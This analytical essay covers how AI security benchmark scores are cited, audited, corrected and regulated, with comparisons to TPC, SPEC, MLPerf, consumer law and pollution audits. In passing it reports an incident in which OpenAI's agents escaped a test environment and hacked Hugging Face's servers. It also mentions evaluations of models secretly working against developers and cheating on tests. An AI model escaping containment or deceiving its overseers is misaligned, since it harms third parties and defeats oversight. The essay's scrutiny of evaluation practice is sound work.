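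A single important omission is better evidence, and Hussain omits AutoPatchBench, which Meta released in April 2025. It is a set of 136 flaws in C and C++ programs that were found by fuzzing, which means feeding a program random input until it crashes. Meta tried several models on 113 of the simpler flaws. For about 60% of them, a model produced a patch that compiled and stopped the original crash. Meta then fuzzed the patched programs further and compared their behaviour with that of the maintainers' repaired versions. Only 5% to 11% of the flaws had a patch that passed these checks. Trail of Bits' 86% and 1Password's 26.0% differ for much the same reason, and Meta had published its results 16 months before 1Password's study.

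Meta also checked its automatic comparison against security experts, who reviewed 44 patches by one model and accepted 5. The automatic comparison had passed 12, including all 5 good ones, so it agreed with the experts on 84.1% of the patches even though 7 of the 12 it passed were wrong. A grader that rejected all 44 would have agreed with the experts on 88.6%. Readers can therefore learn very little from an agreement rate without a breakdown of the mistakes, and this includes the 65.9% match between 1Password's graders and its human reviewers.

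1Password's failure to cite AutoPatchBench mattered because AutoPatchBench offered a way to test patches by running them and a reason to distrust agreement rates. But a paper can cite all the relevant work and still be wrong, and adding this reference without changing anything else would have left 1Password's 6,080 grades just as unreliable. Missing references are among the easier faults for peer reviewers to spot, yet peer review had not kept methodological errors out of the papers that Evertz and colleagues checked.

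Hussain's distinction between papers and blog posts also leaves a gap, because a company could avoid duties that apply only to papers by putting the same number on its blog. AISI's figures for Claude Mythos Preview and Anthropic's for auto mode both appeared as web posts, and other people still quoted them. It is reasonable to expect a literature review only from a paper, but people should be able to trace a number wherever it was first published.

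### How computing benchmarks regulate quotation

Computer makers disputed benchmark scores long before anyone tested language models, and the organizations that run the benchmarks responded with rules on how to quote scores. The Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC) runs benchmarks for databases, and the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) runs them for processors and servers, among other things. MLCommons, the consortium behind the jailbreak benchmark, also runs MLPerf, which measures how fast computer systems train and run AI models.

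In version 6.20 of its policies, TPC (2024) requires a company to file a "full disclosure report" on the day it announces a result, with enough detail for another member to recreate the result. Anyone "knowledgeable, but not expert" must be able to verify a claim about the result from public information. An advertisement can stay short because it has to link to a page that leads to the rest of the information. SPEC last updated its fair use rules on 13 May 2026, and MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* set similar conditions for MLPerf.

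| | TPC | SPEC | MLPerf |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a quotation must include | A link to the result and an "as of" date | A public source, the organisation responsible, the retrieval date and any required metrics | The submitter, benchmark, version and system; in a footnote, the result's ID, source and retrieval date |
| How to label unofficial results | A disclaimer that they are not comparable with official ones | "(nc)" for non-compliant or "(est)" for estimated, where SPEC allows them | "Unverified" next to each score |
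| Permitted comparisons | Official results with each other | The same benchmark and major version, with the basis stated | Compatible MLPerf results, with any differences stated |
| Sanctions | A letter, an order to correct, a fine of up to $10,000, a press release, expulsion | Penalties under a separate process | Removal within three business days, a public statement, a ban on submissions, a permanent mark on the results |

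Two of these ideas would help with AI security scores right away. SPEC requires any table, diagram or abstract with unofficial numbers to make sense on its own, because people often copy these without the surrounding text. Under a similar rule, 1Password would have had to state the limits of its grading in the abstract, beside the 26.0%. MLCommons' ban on comparing results from different tests would stop a seller from treating OpenAI's and Anthropic's matching 3.7% figures as a tie.

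Adopting the comparison rules in full, though, would do harm. MLCommons reviews results only from its members and registered test partners. Everyone else must wait two weeks after a benchmark version's official publication date before publishing a result on it, and must label that result unverified. That matters little for processor speeds, but in AI security, outsiders with a different set-up are often the ones who find the problem. For example, a ban on comparing unofficial results with official ones would have kept Peng and colleagues from comparing their much lower score for one model with EVMbench's. SPEC handles this better by letting researchers compare the two kinds of result as long as readers can tell which is which.

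### Oracle, Nvidia and the limits of enforcement

On 27 August 2009, Oracle began running an advertisement in *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Economist* with the slogan "Sun + Oracle is Faster". It compared an unspecified Oracle and Sun system with IBM's published result on TPC-C, a database benchmark, and said Oracle would release the figures on 14 October. TPC's *Transaction Processing Performance Council Reprimands Oracle Corporation* (2009) announced a fine and an order to stop the advertisement, which had already been out for a month. The fine was $10,000, according to eWeek's *Oracle Fined, Reprimanded for Unsubstantiated Benchmark Claim in Ad* (2009).

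TPC objected that Oracle had no official result when it made the claim, so nobody could check it. TPC did not find that Oracle's system was slower. According to an article quoted in Slashdot's *Oracle Fined For Benchmark Claims* (2009), TPC's administrator said Oracle could use the numbers once it had submitted an audited result. By the same standard, the Anthropic employee who claimed in July 2026 that the company had stopped nearly every attack should have waited for the August results, though those results would not have supported the claim.

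According to the Slashdot article, such fines are infrequent, and the previous one was $5,000, against Microsoft in 2005. Few fines could mean either that most companies obey the rules or that TPC seldom enforces them. The amounts are too small to deter a large company. Under the current policies, the fine for a member's first major violation in four years is between $500 and $2,000, and being named in a press release probably hurts more.

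The Nvidia case is closer to what happens with AI scores. In 2020, Nvidia announced that its systems had beaten the record on TPCx-BB, a data analytics benchmark, by a factor of nearly 20, but it had run its own version of the workload and compared the outcome with official results. In January 2021, TPC declared the comparisons invalid in *NVIDIA Violates the Transaction Processing Performance Council’s Fair Use Policy* (2021). BigDATAwire's *TPC Accuses Nvidia of Violating Rules in Benchmark Test* (2021) reported that Nvidia denied wrongdoing but was working with TPC to submit official results.

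Nvidia's hardware may well have been much faster, but readers cannot interpret the company's comparison of a modified test's result with an official record. AI developers make similar comparisons whenever they set their own model's score, from their own harness, beside a rival's published figure.

### A model citation

AISI's first test of Claude Mythos Preview shows what a full citation of an AI security score could look like. A news story of 1 May 2026 might have put it this way, with a link to AISI's post:

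> Claude Mythos Preview, in the version that AISI tested in April 2026, completed all 32 steps of the simulated network attack "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts.
>
> *Note: AISI, a British government body, ran the test and published the result in April 2026. The model had network access and up to 100 million tokens per attempt. The network had no active defenders. 95% confidence interval: 7% to 65%. Current as of 1 May 2026.*

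The first sentence is short enough for the body of an article, and the note is about as long as the footnotes MLCommons asks for. Because the citation gives the version and a date, it would have stayed accurate when a newer version did better later in May. A story that said only that "Mythos" had a 30% success rate would have seemed wrong within weeks.

A description like "the version that AISI tested in April" is only a stopgap, though. MLPerf gives each reviewed result an ID that anyone can look up. AI developers could similarly give every tested version of a model its own public identifier, including versions they never release.

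The note on a commissioned test should also say who paid for it. For the zero that Anthropic reported for auto mode, the note should say that Trajectory Labs ran the test, that Anthropic paid for it, and that the attacks had been tuned on an older model. A headline has no room for all of this, but it can at least give the count and the tester, as in "AI takes over simulated network in 3 of 10 tries in UK government test".

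Writing out a full citation can also catch mistakes before publication. If CyberScoop had needed to name the exact measure behind the 47% it reported for clean fixes in 1Password's study, its reporter would have checked the paper and found 26.0%. No citation rule would have exposed 1Password's grading errors, so readers depend on corrections to learn about those.

### What a good correction contains

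*I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated* (2026) is a useful example of a correction because it is open about what changed. The article introduces CVE-Bench, in which five models from OpenAI and Poolside try to repair 20 flaws in Python projects. (CAISI's cheating study used a different benchmark with the same name, which is another reason to name a benchmark's maker and version.) A repair counts as working if it passes hidden tests, most of them written by a Claude model.

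According to a note at the top, dated 28 May 2026, five of those tests had rejected valid repairs. Fixing the tests raised each model's score by 3 to 7 percentage points, or two to four of its 60 runs. The ranking stayed the same, but some differences between OpenAI's and Poolside's models became statistically significant. A second note, dated 1 June, records a rewrite that did not change the numbers.

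The first note gives the date, the cause, the size of the change and its effect on the conclusions. It leaves out each model's old score, which would help anyone who had quoted that score find the new one.

The corrected conclusion is also weaker than the article claims. The article reports four comparisons between the two companies' models, with p-values from 0.015 to 0.040, and treats all four as significant. Those values match a one-sided test, which is appropriate only if the author had decided beforehand to look for an advantage in one direction. The usual two-sided test gives 0.029, 0.034, 0.055 and 0.081, so only two of the four fall below the customary 0.05 threshold. Three OpenAI models and two Poolside models make six pairs, but the article gives no result for the two that include GPT-5.4-mini. Each model's 60 runs are also three attempts at each of 20 flaws, so they provide less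 information than runs on 60 separate flaws would. Readers can work this out because the article publishes, for each of the four pairs, how many tasks one model solved and the other did not.

SPEC puts corrections on the results themselves. In early 2024, it ruled that an Intel compiler, a program that turns source code into machine instructions, had used advance knowledge of one part of the CPU 2017 benchmark to speed up that part. SPEC added a note saying so to the results that used the compiler. ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* reports over 2,500 such results, and TechRadar's *SPEC invalidates thousands of benchmark results* reports over 2,600. SPEC had reviewed these results before publishing them, though it doesn't guarantee the accuracy of the results it publishes. Anyone who follows a link to one of them now sees the note beside the original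 number.

TPC does this less well. It keeps a withdrawn result on its public list for 120 days, with a label giving the type of withdrawal, and after that only members can see the record. A company that withdraws a result after a challenge also gets a label stating that the withdrawal is not an admission of error. This probably makes companies more willing to withdraw bad results, but readers never learn what was wrong. However, a result stays open to challenge during its review period even if the company withdraws it, so a company cannot escape scrutiny by publishing a bad result and immediately withdrawing it.

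SPEC's permanent note is the better model for AI security scores. Someone who finds a year-old attack success rate in a sales brochure needs to be able to learn that the evaluator has withdrawn it and why.

SPEC does not require anyone to update a dated claim just because a later result has beaten it. This is sensible, since the claim was true on its date. AISI's result of 3 out of 10, for example, was still correct after a newer version did better. But if AISI had found a fault in its grading, it would have needed to attach a correction to the original post.

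Hussain asked 1Password for a correction or a retraction. A retraction makes sense when the main conclusion no longer stands, and the known errors don't overturn it. Accounting for the kernel bug would lower the share of clean fixes only slightly and strengthen the study's conclusion. A correction is therefore appropriate, but the October update did not include one. If human reviewers regraded a random sample and found that most of the patches were clean fixes after all, 1Password should retract the headline claim.

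### Whether corrections reach people who repeated the figure

In the Nvidia case, one outlet did correct its coverage. In June 2020, BigDATAwire's *Nvidia Destroys TPCx-BB Benchmark with GPUs* (2020) reported speed-ups of 37.1 and 19.5 times. After TPC's ruling seven months later, the site added an editor's note above the article. But the headline and both figures remain, and the note mentions only that the tests violated TPC's fair use policy. It does not explain that Nvidia had compared a modified test with official results, so a reader could take the violation for a formality. One case can't show how often outlets correct their coverage, but this correction was incomplete even with a formal ruling, a press release and an outlet willing to act.

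TPC requires a company that changes or withdraws a result to send every member an alert summarising what has changed. But most journalists and buyers are not members, and TPC can only request that outsiders follow its rules. It also does not count an old, clearly dated press release as active publicity unless someone cites it in new material. Companies therefore don't have to rewrite their archives, but readers still find the old release through search engines.

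AI companies rarely have even an alert system. When 1Password dropped the term "peer review" from its post in October, noze and anyone else who had repeated it could have noticed only by rereading the post. A company that publicises a study usually sends it to a list of journalists, and could easily send a correction to the same list.

The people who receive the correction then have to decide how visible to make it. When TPC judges how serious a misleading claim is under its rules on violations, it considers whether the claim was in the headline or in a passing reference. A site could apply the same test to its corrections and change any headline that contains the wrong figure or a boast based on it.

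## Who could verify claims and make the rules hold?

TPC can fine its members and label results on its own list, but no benchmark body has that power over AI developers' security figures. Checking those figures would require access to what developers don't publish, and some body would need the authority to penalise false claims. By the end of November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had given several outside groups access on negotiated terms, and a few laws covered false claims about catastrophic risks. Neither the access nor the laws helped much with ordinary figures, such as a coding agent's attack success rate.

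### The proposal for frontier AI auditing

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out a detailed plan for outside verification. An auditor would check a developer's safety and security claims and compare its systems and practices with relevant standards. The plan covers "frontier" systems, meaning those no more than a year behind the most capable ones.

Auditors could examine the inside of models, training processes, the allocation of computing power and governance records, and could interview staff. Their access would depend on the audit's scope. For the most sensitive material, the company could limit access to part of the audit team, working on company premises under a strict confidentiality agreement, or give the auditors an AI-generated summary. Someone would have to check that summary, because the AI graders in 1Password's study were often wrong.

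The plan has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how far to trust an audit:

- AAL-1 matches the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI.
- AAL-2 is their near-term goal for the leading companies. Auditors would see more non-public information, rely less on the company's word and examine more of the organisation.
- AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

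A company could therefore still deceive its auditors in any audit that is possible today.

Brundage and colleagues give three reasons why public transparency alone isn't enough. Many details are legitimately confidential, many take expertise to interpret, and public documents rarely show whether a company softened or withheld bad results. The third reason is the strongest for security claims, because an outsider can't count test rounds that a developer never mentioned, but an auditor with access to the logs could. The other two reasons apply less widely. Using only public material, OpenZeppelin found errors in EVMbench's answer key, and Ottenheimer found 1Password's kernel bug figures. Auditors are most useful where the evidence has to stay secret, as with unpatched software flaws.

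To keep auditors independent, the plan would require them to disclose their financial relationships and would impose cooling-off periods on people who move between auditors and AI companies. Standard contract terms would make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues also want new ways of paying auditors, and an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US body that oversees accounting firms, with the power to withdraw accreditation. Companies could correct factual errors but not influence conclusions. Findings would lapse when their assumptions no longer held, for instance after a model update, a rule that would suit security figures well.

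Several of the paper's 48 authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and would probably get more work if companies adopted the plan, so it is worth checking whether the plan is too easy on auditors. Its proposals for accreditation and published assessments of auditors' work suggest that it isn't.

### Government tests, paid tests and embedded evaluators

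Until auditing of this kind exists, outside testing takes three main forms.

| | Who chooses and pays the tester | What the tester can see | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government test | The government | Public products and weights, plus whatever the developer shares | The government, which may keep results secret |
| Commissioned test | The developer | Usually a model or product | Depends on the contract |
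| Embedded evaluation | The developer chooses; funding varies | Internal models, records and staff, within agreed limits | The evaluator, usually subject to redactions |

Government institutes don't depend on developers for fees, but their results may not reach the public. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) reported that US agencies had until 1 August to set up a classified process for benchmarking frontier models. Classified results can guide government decisions, but customers can't use them to check a sales claim.

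Commissioned tests can examine the exact product that customers will use, as Trajectory Labs at least partly did for Claude Code's auto mode. But the developer picks the tester and can restrict what it publishes. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes a contract that can bar the evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

Embedded evaluators work inside the company, where they can follow training and question staff. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to do such work, but its argument is sound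 for dangers that arise during training or internal use. The argument is less relevant to prompt injection figures for a product on sale, because outsiders can attack the product themselves. For those figures, an embedded evaluator would mainly add knowledge of the tests that the developer left out.

### What followed the pledges of September 2026

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in embedded evaluators who could publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman of OpenAI promised outsiders "employee-like access". NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that six companies signed a White House accord at the end of the month that includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord is voluntary and, according to Reuters, does not specify how the reviews should work.

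Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work, and that Anthropic and Accenture have had a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture does not meet that condition, regardless of how much access Faculty gets.

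The companies also wanted more control over publication than their pledges suggested. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict editorial control, although Anthropic's position seemed to have softened three days later. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish. It reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information.

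On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. The table draws on announcements from the assessors and OpenAI, and on press coverage.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Some of the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI can withhold information for security or commercial reasons |
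| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | One training run, with agreed access; a second assessment, of monitoring, is only a preliminary agreement |
| Transluce, a non-profit research lab | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks; OpenAI approves the staff; no published results on internal-only models |
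| Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models | Problems that arise during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

These assessments mostly concern alignment, or whether models do what their developers intend. None of them checks OpenAI's published hacking scores or prompt injection figures. Transluce's comes closest, because it will compare OpenAI's internal tests with how the models behave and could show how well such tests work.

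OpenAI has not yet given outsiders the access that Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) makes similar criticisms and discloses that the magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.

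Some of the terms still improve on those of ordinary commissioned tests. Transluce accepts no payment, will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and will give its unredacted findings to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, under which OpenAI can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo may say so.

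Interviews are useful only if employees feel free to talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If they are, assessors will learn less from interviews, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

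### What deeper access has shown so far

METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI's offices. They had planned to spend two days there but spent six, over three visits. According to Reuters, they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had noticed gaps. If they had stopped after two days, they would have based their report on incomplete records. They also relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the material because there was so much of it, and they acknowledged that the agents had much worse judgement than human researchers.

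Their account is also unusually direct evidence of how dependence on a developer can affect a report. In response to OpenAI's feedback, they changed the report's emphasis and tone, among other things. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed, but that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in had influenced their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction.

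METR had more time at Anthropic, where it studied how much AI is speeding up the company's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and list the kinds of evidence that were missing. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish concedes that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details would help competitors speed up too. He may well be right, but with that evidence redacted, readers have to trust METR instead of Anthropic.

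In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had private data and cast doubt on part of Anthropic's safety case in public, even though Anthropic could redact the report. The review covered automated research, and nobody has published a comparable review of a developer's attack success rates.

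An auditor with perfect access still could not fix a poor test. Alex Mallen of Redwood told NPR in September that it is very difficult to generalize results much beyond the settings of the test. If an auditor confirmed that all 720 attacks on Claude failed and that Anthropic had hidden no other rounds, the result would still not cover attackers who adapt.

### Laws on frontier AI

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations to publish a transparency report when they release a new model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved, but the law does not require them to use any.

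The law also forbids frontier developers to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. There is an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have done at least one of the following:

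- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or a crime such as theft, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Under this definition, a developer that falsely claimed its model could not attack a power grid on its own would probably break the law. A false claim about how much the model helps human hackers might not break it, because the clause on cyberattacks covers only attacks carried out without meaningful human oversight. A false figure for ordinary prompt injection is even less likely to break the law, since a typical attack might expose one user's email. The ban also applies only to frontier developers, so it does not cover 1Password's study or a security company's claims about its own product.

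Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, and only from large developers. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, at most 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue. A developer can be fined for breaking its own published safety framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. Many frameworks are vaguely worded, which makes a violation harder to prove.

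New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's approach. It sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting serious incidents and penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It will probably not cover ordinary prompt injection figures, for the same reason.

Two other state measures deal with auditing. Illinois' SB 315 concerns annual audits, which would not cover most prompt injection figures if they only checked whether a developer followed its policy on catastrophic risk. California's AB 1405, a 2025 bill, provides for a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. A register would help customers identify an auditor, but it would not show that the auditor is competent or independent of the developer.

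The European Union's AI Act goes further by letting a regulator demand the evidence. Developers of general-purpose models must document their testing and share the records with the EU's AI Office on request, with an exemption for some open-source models. Developers of models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training used more than 10^25 operations, must also carry out and document adversarial testing, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Breaking these rules or giving the regulator misleading information can bring a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

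Developers can show compliance by signing a code of practice, which requires them to send the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model. The code lists cyber offence as a systemic risk and generally calls for outside evaluation. The full reports go to the AI Office, and the public gets a summary at most. A developer could therefore give the office careful evidence about a model's hacking ability and still advertise a flattering prompt injection rate that the office had not examined.

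### Consumer law

General consumer law covers more security claims than these AI laws do. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive claims in almost any industry, and it expects advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. If an advertisement says tests prove something, the company must have those tests. But it does not have to publish them, so the rule gives customers no way to check a figure themselves.

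A federal appeals court applied this rule to selective reporting in *POM Wonderful v. FTC* (2015). The company had advertised its pomegranate juice with a study of 19 patients in which arterial plaque seemed to shrink by 30%, but did not mention a later study of 289 people that found no significant difference by the end. The court upheld the FTC's finding that the advertising was deceptive. By the same reasoning, it would be deceptive for a developer to advertise one test round with no successful attacks and omit nine rounds with worse results, even if the published number was correct.

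The FTC has already applied the rule to an AI accuracy claim. In 2025, it settled with Workado, which had advertised its AI-text detector as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing found 53% accuracy on general content. The case ended without a court judgment, but the dispute closely resembles those over AI security scores because the product did much worse outside the conditions it suited.

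FTC enforcement is slow. The FTC brought its case against POM in 2010 and the appeals court ruled more than four years later, whereas AISI's first figure for Claude Mythos Preview was out of date after a month. A first FTC case often ends in an order about future advertising, with penalties only if the company breaks it. The law also applies to commercial claims, so a research paper that isn't promoting anything may fall outside it.

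In 2026, the FTC opened an industry-wide inquiry into AI developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI. An official confirmed the inquiry on 30 September, but its existence does not mean that any company broke the law. Tom's Guide mentions it only in passing, and it is unclear from public reports whether the inquiry covers published security figures.

California went further on 16 November, when its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law. He also alleges in the lawsuit that OpenAI's promises about safety and security are deceptive, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI says the suit singles it out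 for a problem every major developer has found, and that the company has been open about its response.

The suit tests whether a general law can reach security promises that fall outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. Bonta is seeking $2,500 per violation and OpenAI's profits from the practices at issue (Bonk, 2026, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*). The total could be large if the court counts each affected user separately. So far these are only allegations, and the case is mainly about how OpenAI ran its tests, so it may never settle how accurate a published attack success rate has to be.

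### Auditors' pay in Gujarat

The best evidence that independence rules change auditors' behaviour comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain industrial plants had to submit environmental audits from auditors they chose and paid themselves. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared this system with an alternative at 473 plants over two years. About half the plants, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians repeated some measurements to check the auditors' work, and in the second year, auditors earned more for accuracy.

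Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in the air, when 59% actually did. Many reported readings were just below the legal limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and the plants responded by cutting their pollution an average of about 0.2 standard deviations.

The old system closely resembles a commissioned security test. The study shows that this arrangement can produce badly wrong reports across a whole industry, and that changing it can fix most of them. It does not show that Trajectory Labs or anyone else has slanted a result. Because the researchers changed several things together, they could not fully separate the effects of random assignment, central payment, repeat checks and bonuses. A developer that adopted only one of these could not count on the same improvement.

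Repeat checks would be harder to use in AI security, where two honest tests of the same AI model often give different numbers. Suppose an auditor gains G from a lenient report and has a chance q of being exposed and losing L. The auditor does better by being honest when qL is greater than G. If one report in five were checked and every false report among them were exposed, L would have to be more than five times G. But a checker has to allow for chance differences between tests, so a slightly lenient report could go undetected, which lowers q and requires a larger L.

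Random assignment also needs a large pool of qualified auditors, and AI security doesn't have one. METR alone has worked inside both OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Reuters, one measure under discussion would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That would protect trade secrets but make the pool even smaller. Gujarat's regulator could also punish plants that broke pollution limits, so accurate audits gave plants a reason to pollute less. No regulator sets a maximum attack success rate for AI agents, so an honest report would give a developer a reason to improve security only if customers acted on it.

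### Registered trials of heart treatments

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) provides evidence on declaring a test's main measure in advance. It covers 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0005).

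The later researchers had publicly registered their trials, including the main outcome, before publishing results, while the earlier ones had not. Researchers who have not named a main outcome can look at several and emphasise whichever came out well. Of the 25 later trials, 12 found a significant benefit on an outcome related to heart disease other than the main one. Without registration, some of those might have been published as successes.

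This is weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment because nobody assigned registration at random. The registered trials were also all more recent, so anything else that changed around 2000 could have contributed. For example, ordinary treatment had improved, which left less room for a new drug to help. Kaplan and Irvin found that neither industry sponsorship nor the use of placebos explained the trend, but they could not rule out every alternative. The fall from 57% to 8% is therefore not a reliable estimate of registration's effect.

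Registering the main measure in advance would also help with AI security figures. A developer that had registered "share of browser environments with at least one successful attack" could not quietly switch to the share of attempts after seeing the results. But registration works in medicine partly because a large trial takes years and hundreds of patients, so running ten in secret and registering only the best is hard. An AI developer can run ten rounds of automated attacks in a week and then register the eleventh, already knowing roughly how it will turn out. Medical journals also began refusing unregistered trials in 2005, while a developer can publish an unregistered security figure on its own website.
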